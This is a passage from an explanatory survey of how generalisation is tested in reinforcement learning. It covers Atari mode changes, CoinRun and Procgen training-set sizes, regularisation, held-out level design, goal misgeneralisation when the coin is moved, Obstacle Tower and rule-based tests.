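Witty and colleagues chose their own alterations, which lets experimenters pick changes that suit their argument. Farebrother and colleagues avoided this by using game modes that the original designers had made for human players. They trained DQN for 50 million frames in the default mode of each of four games, then tested it in other modes for 100 episodes, averaging over five runs. For comparison, they trained another agent from scratch in each of the other modes.

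| Game and new mode | Default agent, default mode | Default agent, new mode | Agent trained in new mode |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Freeway, some cars change speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, more and faster vehicles | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Hero, start at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 699 | 259 | 754 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 699 | 179 | 518 |

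The last column is needed to interpret the drops. In Hero, the default agent's score fell by almost 9,000 points, but the later levels are so much harder that an agent trained on them reached only 1,425. In Freeway with changing speeds, the default agent lost half its score even though the new mode was barely harder than the old one. With more and faster vehicles, the default agent scored 0.2, while a program that only repeats the best single action scored 5.0.

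The researchers also tested the Freeway agent every 500,000 frames during training. In the two modes with faster vehicles, its score rose and then fell as training on the default mode continued. This pattern is the usual sign of overfitting in supervised learning, and it was not visible in the training score.

Regularisation helped in some modes. The team penalised large weights and used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. This raised the score from 15.8 to 20.6 in Freeway with changing speeds and from 259 to 456 in Space Invaders with moving shields, although the Space Invaders result varied widely between runs. In Breakout the score fell from 43.4 to 31.0. The researchers had tuned the regularisation on Freeway partly with evaluation performance in mind, so the Freeway gain may somewhat overstate the benefit.

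### Games made easier

New modes are often harder, so we should expect some drop in score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* addresses this by making games easier or changing only their appearance. Its software, HackAtari, overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs. The researchers tested agents on 17 games with one to four changes each. All tests used sticky actions and no-op starts, so even the scores in the original games were measured with added randomness.

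The table gives some of the scores before and after a change, averaged over the middle half of the episodes. IMPALA distributes training over many machines and uses a larger network than DQN.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pong, opponent stays still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
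| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner, static flying enemies | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

The agents' reliance on the computer's paddle explains the Pong result. The paddle normally follows the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height, and earlier work had found that agents use it. A stationary opponent removes that cue, even though it makes the game easier for anyone who watches the ball.

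Other drops are harder to interpret. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys, so removing the monkeys also removes a source of reward. But a score of zero means that PPO and IMPALA typically neither picked up fruit nor reached the young kangaroo at the top, even with nothing in their way. The Star Gunner scores show that the same change can help one agent and hurt another.

The researchers compared the agents with people on 15 games, with one change to each game. The paper reports 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. People practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the changed version for 15 minutes each. They improved on 13 games and did worse on two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, which held up better than the other pixel-based agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games.

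This comparison favours people in two ways. The team deliberately chose changes that hurt most agents and that they expected people to handle well. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the changed game, while the agents' weights were frozen. The study is good evidence that the changed games are not too hard to play, but its figures exaggerate the typical difference between people and agents.

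*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) reimplements Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly. PPO agents trained on 15 of the original games also scored lower in most of the modified versions, including some simplified ones. The team warns that a modification may change a game's aim or best strategy, which would make a drop in score hard to interpret. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, dynamics, rewards and difficulty separately.

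In *Physical Atari* (2026), agents trained for six hours to play six games through a robot. In all six games, they scored higher on the robot they had trained with than on another one. In Pong, even a tiny mismatch in timing could badly hurt performance. Sticky actions also disturb timing, but at random, while a different robot may shift the timing of every move in the same direction.

### Does a train-test split make sense when agents choose their own data?

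Experimenters who change the board, the rules or the opponent are in effect testing on held-out levels. But Witty and colleagues argue that the traditional split between training and test sets is misleading in reinforcement learning. A reinforcement-learning agent produces its data by acting, whereas in supervised learning the data exist before training begins.

Suppose an experimenter records everything an agent experiences in Amidar, excludes a tenth of the records from learning, and tests the agent on that tenth. If the agent spent all its training in one corner of the board, the held-out records come from that corner too, so the agent could pass the test without having learned to play on the rest of the board. The test measures how well the agent uses the data it collected, but it doesn't measure whether the agent collected the right data.

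This is a good argument against holding out records of experience, but it does not apply to holding out levels. In the maze experiments and the Atari modes, the frozen agent has to act in the new environment, and its choices determine which states it meets. If it explored too little in training, its test score will suffer. Farebrother and colleagues make a similar distinction when they define generalisation over tasks rather than individual samples. The unreachable states that Witty and colleagues recommend are also similar to held-out levels.

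Two agents that train on the same 100 levels may have very different experiences, and one may score higher on the test simply because it explored more. In Amidar, taking 50 random actions at the start of each training episode almost doubled the agent's reward on every kind of altered board, with no change to the network. Held-out levels can show which agent copes better with new conditions, but to credit the result to the network, experimenters also have to control for what each agent experienced in training.

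## How many training levels does an informative comparison need?

In the maze experiments by Zhang and colleagues, both kinds of network failed on new mazes after training on 10 levels, and both did well after training on 10,000. Training on too few or too many levels can therefore hide a real difference between two methods. The best guide to how many levels to use is the CoinRun study, in which Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on nine different numbers of levels.

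### CoinRun, from 100 levels to an unlimited supply

In CoinRun, the character starts at the left end of a level and the coin is always at the right end. An episode ends when the character touches an obstacle or a moving enemy, reaches the coin, or uses up 1,000 steps. Only the coin gives a reward, so an agent's score is the percentage of levels it solves. Because of where the coin is placed, it is impossible to tell from this score whether an agent looks for coins or just runs right. The generator gives each level a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects its length, its height and how often obstacles appear. A very good agent needs 50 to 500 steps per level.

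Cobbe and colleagues used eight training sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, plus an unlimited supply in which almost every episode brought a new level. They trained every agent with PPO for 256 million steps. The agent with the unlimited supply played about 2 million levels in that time. In the same number of episodes, an agent would play each level about 20,000 times if it had 100 levels and about 125 times if it had 16,000. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with new training sets and calculated each score from 10,000 episodes with the trained agent.

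They did all this for two convolutional networks. Nature-CNN has three convolutional layers and comes from early work on Atari. Impala is the deeper network that Trumpp and colleagues later modified. The table gives the mean percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Nature, training | Nature, test | Impala, training | Impala, test |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 99.39 | 66.58 |
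| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 99.16 | 80.25 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 97.71 | 84.84 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 97.70 | 95.87 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 98.04 | 97.77 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 98.11 | 98.29 |

With 500 training levels, the two networks' scores differ by 1.3 points in training and 9.7 points in testing. The testing gap is much larger than the variation between repetitions, which had standard deviations of about one point or less. With 100 training levels, the networks score almost the same in both training and testing, so an experimenter who had tried only 100 levels would have concluded that the choice of network made no difference.

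### Too few levels and too many

Since Δtest = Δtrain − Δgap, Impala's lead on new levels equals its lead in training score plus the amount by which its train-test gap is smaller.

| Training levels | Impala's lead in testing | Part visible in training | Part due to a smaller gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 500 | 9.7 | 1.3 | 8.4 |
| 4,000 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| 16,000 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 1.4 |

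With 100 training levels, both agents do badly on new levels, and the better network has too little variety to learn from. A score of 67% is low for CoinRun because many of its levels are easy. In a later version of the game, an agent trained without seeing the screen still earned about half the maximum reward.

With 16,000 levels, the gap between training and test scores has almost closed for both networks. Impala is still clearly better, but the training scores already show most of its advantage, because the smaller network cannot master so many levels even in training. If both networks could master the environment, the comparison would show no difference in their test scores.

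Testing on held-out levels is therefore most informative when the number of training levels is between these extremes. The agent should have enough training levels to learn something general, but few enough that its test score stays well below its training score.

A similar pattern appears in robot control, where each "level" is a robot with a different body. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) compares a new method with another after training on 25, 50, 75 and 100 robots. The new method's advantage on unseen robots was most consistent with 50 or more training robots, and it grew with the number of robots, most clearly on sloping ground. Evidently, 100 robots were too few to reach the point where the advantage would shrink again.

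### Why researchers settled on 500 levels, or 200

In announcing CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues called 500 levels "an ideal training set for a benchmark" because their baseline agents struggled to generalise from so few. They wanted a test on which future methods could improve. The difference between the two CoinRun networks on new levels was largest at 4,000 training levels, but Impala already solves 96% of new levels at that point, leaving little room for a better method to show its advantage. With 500 training levels it solves 80%, which leaves more room.

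The most informative number of levels therefore depends on the methods being compared, and it should fall as methods improve. It also depends on how difficult the levels are. In *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training*, Mohamad, Ponzio and Descombes (2026) trained PPO agents on 500 easy levels of several Procgen games, more than the 200 usually recommended for easy mode. Their method improved both training and test scores, but the gap between the two was so small that they could not isolate the method's effect on generalisation. They then used a task where agents had to find a patch of tissue in a microscope image. Agents overfitted much more strongly on this task, and the method reduced the gap.

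The recommendation of 200 easy levels comes from the study that introduced Procgen. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, first trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels in each of the 16 games. They then recommended 500 levels in hard mode, near the point where agents begin to generalise, because repeating the full experiment for every new method would cost too much. Training one agent for the standard 200 million steps took about 24 hours on a graphics processor. With three runs in each of 16 games, a single method at a single training-set size would need

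$$16 \times 3 \times 24 = 1{,}152 \text{ hours}.$$

Easy mode cuts this to about 144 hours because each agent trains for 25 million steps. The researchers recommended 200 training levels for easy mode. In both modes, they tested agents on levels drawn from the game's full supply, which is so large that a training level is very unlikely to turn up.

A new environment has no such recommendation. Experimenters can train a baseline agent on a few widely spaced numbers of levels, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and look for the range where its test score has started to rise but is still well below its training score. Comparing the methods at two points in that range would also show whether the result depends on the exact number of levels.

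If one agent trains on 100 levels and another on a separately generated 1,000, the second set may happen to contain easier levels. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) reduced this problem in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* by nesting their training sets, so that every level in a smaller set also belonged to the larger ones.

### Different environments need different numbers of levels

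Cobbe and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment in two other environments, with three runs for each training-set size. In both, they used the Impala network followed by a memory component.

In the maze environment RandomMazes, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, the scores were 99% and 87%, and the gap between training and new mazes disappeared only at around 128,000. In CoinRun, the same kind of network, but without memory, had nearly closed the gap by 4,000 levels. Training on 16,000 levels is therefore too many for an informative comparison of good networks in CoinRun, but not in RandomMazes.

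In the other environment, CoinRun-Platforms, an agent must explore a larger level and collect several coins. Each coin gives a reward of 1, and collecting them all gives another 9. The gap between training and test performance was very large with 100 training levels and almost gone with 6,400, although the agents were still far from playing perfectly.

The number of levels needed also varied across the Procgen games. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. In some games, however, the gap was small only because the agents did badly on both the training levels and new ones.

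The number of training levels needed also depends on the learning method. In *Latent learning* (2025), grid-world agents learned either by copying an expert on 100 maps or by reinforcement on 3,072. When the researchers reduced the reinforcement-learning set to 100 maps, test performance fell sharply. They suggest that the two training methods favour different solutions but leave the cause open.

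### Why more levels can raise the training score

In CoinRun, the smaller network's training score fell from 99% with 100 training levels to 89% with 16,000. We might expect this because a larger training set is harder to memorise. In CoinRun-Platforms, the training score fell at first and then rose as the training set grew.

| Training levels | Training score | Test score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 14.04 | 2.22 |
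| 400 | 12.16 | 5.74 |
| 1,600 | 10.36 | 8.91 |
| 6,400 | 11.71 | 11.38 |
| 102,400 | 13.84 | 13.75 |
| Unlimited | 15.96 | 15.89 |

Every agent trained for 2 billion steps, so the agents with more levels did not get more practice. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an *implicit curriculum*. A large random set contains many easy and intermediate levels, so an agent can learn to jump between platforms on an easy level and then use that skill on a harder one. With 100 levels, an agent can do well by memorising each one. With 1,600, it has too many to memorise but apparently too little variety to learn the general skills well. As the set grows further, the agent improves at levels in general, including those in its training set.

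Cobbe and colleagues found the same rise in many Procgen games and connected it to exploration, since an agent that never reaches a reward has nothing to learn from. To show how severe this can be, they trained agents on only one difficult level in each of eight games. The agents still had a mean return of zero after 200 million steps. The same algorithm can learn these games when it trains on a variety of levels, presumably because it finds rewards on the easier ones first.

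The training score does not always recover as levels are added. McKee and colleagues trained agents on 1 to 10,000 levels of four multiplayer games, including a cooking game and a version of capture the flag. Training on more levels raised scores on 100 held-out levels and narrowed the train-test gap, but training scores tended to fall slightly. The games may explain why these results differ from those of Cobbe and colleagues, but the training schedules also differed. McKee and colleagues trained each agent until its rewards stopped improving, while Cobbe and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of steps, which favours any training set that helps agents learn quickly.

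Both patterns narrow the gap between training and test scores, but for different reasons. If an agent's training score falls from 14 to 10 while its test score stays at 8, the gap shrinks from 6 to 2 even though the agent is no better at new levels. Test scores rose in all of these experiments, so the agents did improve at new levels, but readers could not have told this from the gap alone.

### Regularisation with 500 training levels

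Cobbe and colleagues could test methods for reducing overfitting because they had a training set on which agents clearly overfitted. They trained Impala agents on 500 CoinRun levels and tried five kinds of method, repeating each experiment three to five times.

*L2 regularisation* penalises large weights. With weights θ~i~ and penalty strength *w*, the penalty is

$$w \sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

L2 regularisation worked best at a strength of *w* = 10^−4^, and dropout worked best when it switched off 10% of the network's units at a time. Both methods reduced the gap between training and test performance, but L2 regularisation reduced it more.

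For *data augmentation*, the researchers covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours so that the agent could not rely on any one detail of a level's appearance. *Batch normalisation* rescales the signals inside the network using their mean and spread over a batch of observations. Both clearly raised the test score. Combining them with L2 regularisation did only slightly better than using one of the three alone. The researchers took this as a sign that all three address similar causes of overfitting.

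Adding randomness produced the largest improvement. In one version, the environment sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. In the other, the researchers increased PPO's *entropy bonus*, a term in the training objective that rewards the agent for spreading probability over several actions. The two changes helped about equally. These agents and the ones with dropout learned more slowly, so they trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as the agents with L2 regularisation. The ranking of the methods is therefore less certain than the finding that all of them helped.

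In the maze experiments by Zhang and colleagues, noise during training raised test scores only a little. Their environments and kinds of noise differed from those in the CoinRun experiments, and the CoinRun researchers expected the benefit to vary a lot between environments.

Reinforcement-learning researchers had seen little benefit in such methods while they tested agents on the levels used for training. When they announced CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues concluded that their own earlier agents had been overfitting too.

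Later results were less uniform. In a 2020 competition based on Procgen, Microsoft Research's team, MSRL, found that L2 regularisation and careful tuning greatly improved PPO but that data augmentation, batch normalisation and dropout did not help. The winning team used data augmentation and found that small random shifts of the image worked most consistently. Mohamad and colleagues also cite a 2019 study in which batch normalisation lowered performance in a dungeon game.

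Mohamad and colleagues offer an explanation for the conflicting results. Batch normalisation uses the current batch's statistics when the network is learning and a running average when the agent is playing, and dropout is active only during learning. The policy that collects the experience therefore differs slightly from the policy that the algorithm updates. PPO depends on keeping each change to the policy small, and this mismatch can push an update past the limit. In some of their experiments, the agent's rewards rose and then suddenly collapsed. Their remedy is to finish each round of learning with updates in which the network behaves as it does during play.

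Mohamad and colleagues had trouble with batch normalisation in two Procgen games, one of them CoinRun, although it had helped in the original CoinRun study. This may be because the training workers in the original study normalised with the statistics of the current batch, while Mohamad and colleagues used the running average whenever the agent was collecting experience. They also used a different network, already trained on photographs, so the comparison does not show whether the normalisation procedure was responsible.

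### Agents that learned a fixed sequence of levels

Atari games usually present the same challenges in the same order, and an agent that gets further as it trains seems to be getting better at the game. Cobbe and colleagues used Procgen to test how much this progress reflects skill at the game. They trained agents on a fixed sequence of easy levels. Every episode began on the first level, and the agent advanced each time it completed a level until its first failure ended the episode.

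The sequence of levels had no end, but agents rarely got past the twentieth in any game. In most games, they became competent at the first several levels, which raised their training scores. The researchers then tested them on sequences of randomly chosen levels from the same games. The scores were so low that the researchers concluded the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

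These agents could have met any number of levels, but because they had to pass the early ones first, they trained on a small set and played its first level far more often than the rest. A comparison therefore depends on how many levels the agents actually experience, which can be far fewer than the environment contains.

### Why not train on unlimited levels?

A generator that can build billions of levels seems to avoid the problem. If every training episode uses a new level, an agent cannot memorise any of them, and its training score already measures performance on levels it has not seen before. Experimenters could then compare how fast different agents learn. Cobbe and colleagues accept this as a reasonable substitute for a test on held-out levels. In CoinRun, both comparisons favour Impala, which learns much faster than the smaller network when levels are unlimited.

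They still prefer a fixed training set, because an agent may learn faster for reasons unrelated to generalisation. For example, a better learning rate can help it learn from a constant stream of new levels without helping it generalise from a few.

The 2020 competition provides some evidence that the two abilities differ. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports the ten finalists' results on 20 games, including four that the teams had never seen. The organisers trained each entry for 8 million steps per game, once with unlimited levels and once with 200, and tested it on 1,000 random levels both times. A score of 1 is roughly the best possible.

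| Team | Score after unlimited levels | Score after 200 levels |
|:---|---:|---:|
| TRI | 0.768 (1st) | 0.608 (1st) |
| Joao Schapke | 0.734 (2nd) | 0.445 (8th) |
| three_thirds | 0.692 (6th) | 0.369 (10th) |
| MSRL | 0.670 (7th) | 0.529 (2nd) |
| ttom | 0.639 (9th) | 0.494 (4th) |

The same team came first in both rankings, but the other teams changed places considerably. The rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.3 across all ten finalists, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. When agents were trained on only 200 levels, the score of MSRL, which relied on L2 regularisation, fell by 0.14, while Schapke's fell by 0.29.

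This evidence is limited because teams could enter different programs in the two rankings, each score is the best of three trials, and 8 million steps is a short training run. Even so, the order changes enough between the rankings that inferring one from the other is risky.

Which ranking matters depends on how the agent will be trained in practice. Someone who can freely use a good level generator should train on as many levels as possible and compare methods that way. Many engineers can't, and a limited training set imitates their shortage of training conditions. *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (Jesson and Jiang, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns in a few cities and then has to drive in others.

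### Procgen results since 2020

Training on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps has become the most common way to use Procgen. Jesson and Jiang worked in this setting with VSOP, a method related to PPO that puts more emphasis on exploration. They gave the network the last 16 frames instead of one and replaced its filters with twice as many that also span time. The mean test score over the 16 games rose from 0.42 to 0.64, where 1 is roughly the best possible score. A smaller change, with eight frames and no extra filters, did not help PPO and made it worse in some games. Jesson and Jiang suspect that PPO does not collect enough informative experience to benefit from a more capable network, but they had no computing power left to test this.

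Trumpp and colleagues report that the largest version of Impoola, their network that averages each visual feature over the image, scored 17% higher on new levels than the largest Impala network, with 35% fewer weights. They found the idea through a programming mistake that removed most of the weights from one layer of an Impala network but did the agent little harm. The competitor listed above as ttom had already used the same kind of averaging in 2020, along with several other changes, and placed fourth after training on 200 levels but ninth with unlimited levels. In hard mode, Trumpp and colleagues trained on 1,000 levels rather than 500 and for half the recommended number of steps, so their hard-mode scores are not directly comparable with those from the original setting.

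In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) made substantial gains in BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot, where rewards come often, but Chaser, Heist and Maze remained difficult for their agents. In Heist, a player must find keys and open a series of locks to reach a gem. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) found that PPO agents trained on 200 Heist levels for 8 million steps did no better on new levels than an agent acting at random.

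*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) tests a regularisation penalty that favours simpler functions, using 500 hard levels. The penalty raised final test scores in Dodgeball, FruitBot and StarPilot and sped up learning in Jumper. The study covers only these four of the 16 games, so it doesn't show how widely the benefit extends.

An experiment can use Procgen without testing generalisation. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains agents on 200 fixed levels, half easy and half hard, in all 16 games. Its main Procgen scores come from one episode on each of those same 200 levels. Such scores can show whether a new method learns its training levels better, but not whether the improvement would carry over to unseen levels.

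## Which levels should be held out for testing?

Held-out levels can reveal a weakness only if they differ from the training levels in a way that exposes it. New mazes from the same generator test whether an agent can handle new layouts, but not whether it can handle a kind of wall that the generator never builds. Experimenters therefore need to decide which differences matter before they choose test levels, and they need to avoid using those levels to make any choice while developing the agent.

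### Holding out level seeds

When a generator builds each level from a level seed alone, the experimenter controls little except the number of training levels. Kirk and colleagues describe three ways to divide the levels:

- The agent trains on one level, and the test uses the generator's full supply.
- The agent trains on a small random set of levels, and the test again uses the full supply. Procgen works this way.
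- The agent trains on the full supply except for a few level seeds, which the experimenter reserves for the test.

They found no benchmark with purely generated levels that trains agents on a single level, probably because the test would be so hard. Training on almost all levels is common in environments that were not designed to study generalisation, such as one based on the dungeon game NetHack. The resulting test is easy, since it can detect little besides memorisation.

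Kirk and colleagues nevertheless recommend this easy test as the default for all reinforcement learning research, even when the research isn't about generalisation. They argue that it resembles more real uses than the older practice of testing agents where they trained, which they would treat as a special case. The test takes little extra work where a generator exists, because the experimenter only has to set aside some level seeds and run the frozen policy on them.

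Kirk and colleagues are more critical of environments that offer only level seeds. Suppose an agent fails on a fifth of the new levels in a platform game. The experimenter can't tell from the seeds whether wide gaps, fast enemies or unfamiliar backgrounds caused the failures, and can't request the same level with a wider gap. Finding the cause means labelling the levels by hand or working through the generator's code. They recommend environments in which a generator supplies variety and the experimenter sets the properties under study. In MiniHack, for example, researchers can specify as much of a level as they like and let the generator fill in the rest.

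### Interpolation, new combinations and extrapolation

Experimenters who can set a level's properties directly can choose how the test levels differ from the training levels. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a simulated world with adjustable friction and gravity. Each training level sets either friction or gravity to a value between 0.5 and 1 and keeps the other at 1.

| Type of test | Examples (friction, gravity) | Relation to training |
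|:---|:---|:---|
| Interpolation | (0.5, 1), (1, 1) | The pair lies within the training conditions |
| Combinatorial interpolation | (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.9) | Each value occurred in training, but never together |
| Extrapolation | (0.2, 0.5), (1.1, 1.5) | At least one value lies outside the training range |

The survey also describes combinatorial interpolation as testing inside the *convex hull* of the training conditions, the region that contains every point on a straight line between any two of them. Here the hull is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, so the survey's own two examples, which add up to 1.0 and 1.4, fall outside it. The pair (0.8, 0.8) would satisfy both descriptions, but it is probably an easier test than (0.5, 0.5), where both properties are at their lowest. Experimenters should therefore report the actual values as well as the label.

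New combinations are hard in this example because friction and gravity never vary together in training, so the agent has no experience of how they interact. Training on a wider range of combinations would make the test easier.

Some properties, such as friction or the number of enemies, have a natural order, while others, such as colour schemes, do not. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered property to be easiest and extrapolation to a new value of an unordered one to be hardest. They see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to handle entirely unseen values. An agent would need other help, such as built-in knowledge or the ability to adapt during the test.

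For robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, distinguish changes in the task, the environment and the robot's body. A robot that recognises a new cup may still be unable to grip it, and a movement that one arm can make may be impossible for another. The survey notes that several of these changes can happen together, which makes it hard to identify what the robot must adapt to. If a test introduces a new cup, a new kitchen and a new arm at once, a low score will not reveal the cause. Testing the changes separately, and then in combination, would show which ones lower the score.

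### Agents that ran past the coin

CoinRun always places its coin at the right end of the level, so the original scores could not show whether agents were looking for the coin or just running right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two explanations by moving the coin. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels with the coin in its usual place against the end wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

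The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in the new conditions but seems to use them to pursue something other than the intended goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck. Both failures lower the test score, so the researchers counted them separately.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Agents that had trained only with the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than this baseline, so they may not have been entirely indifferent to it.

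Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment in *CoinRun*, with the same number of training levels and steps. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%. They suggest that the agent's small lead may come only from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. Without this baseline, 59% would look like partial success at finding coins.

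They score agents differently from Langosco and colleagues, and they wrote their paper to present a proprietary method, which reached 71.70%. The agent using this method explored some of the changed levels, received a human's choice between two possible goals and then trained further, so its score is not a zero-shot result.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents became much less likely to run past it, and doing so in more levels helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. The 100,000 different layouts had not prevented the problem because none of them varied the coin's position, which was the property that the test changed.

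The amount of variety needed depends on the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, and gradually enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear during training. The agents kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

Moving the coin does not show whether the original agents had learned to move right or to move to the end wall, and ordinary levels cannot distinguish the two either. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got that far, which supports the first explanation.

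Sometimes the training levels don't determine the right behaviour in a test level. In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. That is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, and nothing in training indicated which mattered.

### New towers and a new visual theme

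*Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) includes a weak and a strong test in one game. The player climbs a generated three-dimensional tower, solving puzzles, finding keys and avoiding hazards on each floor. In the *weak* test, agents train on 100 towers and are tested on five new ones. The *strong* test also changes the visual theme, which determines the textures and the shapes of objects. Agents train on the Ancient and Moorish themes and are tested on the Industrial theme.

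They trained PPO and Rainbow agents for 20 million steps, either on one fixed tower or on 100. Fifteen employees of Unity Technologies, which made the game, also played it after five minutes of practice. The table gives the mean number of floors completed.

| Player | Fixed tower | New towers (weak test) | New towers and theme (strong test) |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO, trained on one tower | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
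| PPO, trained on 100 towers | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Rainbow, trained on one tower | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Rainbow, trained on 100 towers | 4.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| People | 15.2 | 15.6 | 9.3 |

The Rainbow agent trained only on the fixed tower scored higher there than the one trained on 100 towers, but lower on new towers. The agent trained on 100 towers then lost most of its remaining score when the theme changed. The weak test alone would have shown that this agent coped fairly well with new layouts, but not that it depended on familiar textures.

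The strong test changes both layout and appearance, while the weak test changes only layout and so shows how much of the drop comes from layout alone. Only one theme was held out, however, and another might be easier or harder. People also completed fewer floors in the strong test, although the groups were small and participants could keep learning as they played.

After training on 100 towers, PPO completed 0.4 fewer floors on the strong test than on the fixed tower. The drop was small only because PPO could barely complete one floor anywhere.

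### Generated levels and levels designed by people

An agent can also overfit to a level generator, which reflects its programmer's idea of what a level looks like. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues (2018) tested this in four arcade games that already had five human-designed levels each. They wrote a level generator with adjustable difficulty for each game and gave the agent a new level in every training episode.

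They compared two training methods. In one, the generator always produced levels of maximum difficulty. In the other, the difficulty rose by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, after each win and fell by the same amount after each loss. For each game, the table shows the method that did better on hard generated levels. It gives scores as a percentage of the maximum and combines the five human-designed levels, since the levels have different maximum scores.

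| Game | Difficulty in training | New generated levels | Human-designed levels |
|:---|:---|---:|---:|
| Zelda | Adjusted to the agent | 66% | 29% |
| Solarfox | Always maximum | 63% | 62% |
| Frogs | Adjusted to the agent | 57% | 0% |
| Boulderdash | Always maximum | 28% | 14% |

In Frogs, a player crosses roads and rivers to reach a goal at the top of the screen. The agent won more than half of the new generated levels but none of the human-designed ones. A test on new level seeds would not have revealed this failure. In Solarfox, the agent did equally well on both kinds of level, although the researchers had completed only one run with that training method.

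To look for differences between the two kinds of level, the team then generated 1,000 hard levels per game, reduced each level to two coordinates that captured the main variation among levels, and plotted them alongside the human-designed ones. One human-designed Frogs level had a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four lay near a small cluster of generated levels, but the agents lost on those four too. In Boulderdash, all five human-designed levels lay far from the generated ones, yet the agent still scored better than random play on them. Such a plot can expose gaps in a generator, but it apparently doesn't reliably predict how an agent will perform.

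In Zelda, an agent trained only on the first human-designed level scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level but did worse than random play on three of the other four. It had learned habits that hurt its performance on those three.

### Holding out the rules

*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) held out the rules by which an environment changes and kept its appearance, actions and goal the same. The agent sees a row of 32 cells, each black or white, and has 32 steps to make them all white. At each step it flips one cell, and then every cell updates at once according to a hidden rule based only on the colours of that cell and its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2^8^ = 256 possible rules. The rule stays fixed within an episode but changes between episodes. Agents trained on one set of rules and were tested on 30 others.

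Pan compared seven learning methods with 20 runs each. The methods succeeded in 6.2% to 8.2% of episodes with the training rules and 3.6% to 5.6% with the held-out ones. The drop was two or three percentage points, or between 30% and 42% of the training score. Because training scores were so low, no method could have dropped by more than about eight points.

The scores are low partly because the task can be very hard, or even impossible, under some rules. A planning program that was given the true rule and evaluated 512 possible sequences of actions before each move reached only 18.7%. It planned just eight steps ahead, so this is not an upper limit. Another program, which kept track of the rules that fitted its observations, reached 27.3% with the training rules and 20.2% with the held-out ones.

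Impossible goals don't account for all of it, though. Pan also trained two of the methods on single rules, which removes the need to generalise. Both succeeded almost every time with two of the rules and never with the other four. One of those four, rule 204, leaves every cell as it is, so an agent could win by turning the black cells white one at a time. If a method can't learn to do that, its score on new rules is poor evidence of how well it generalises.

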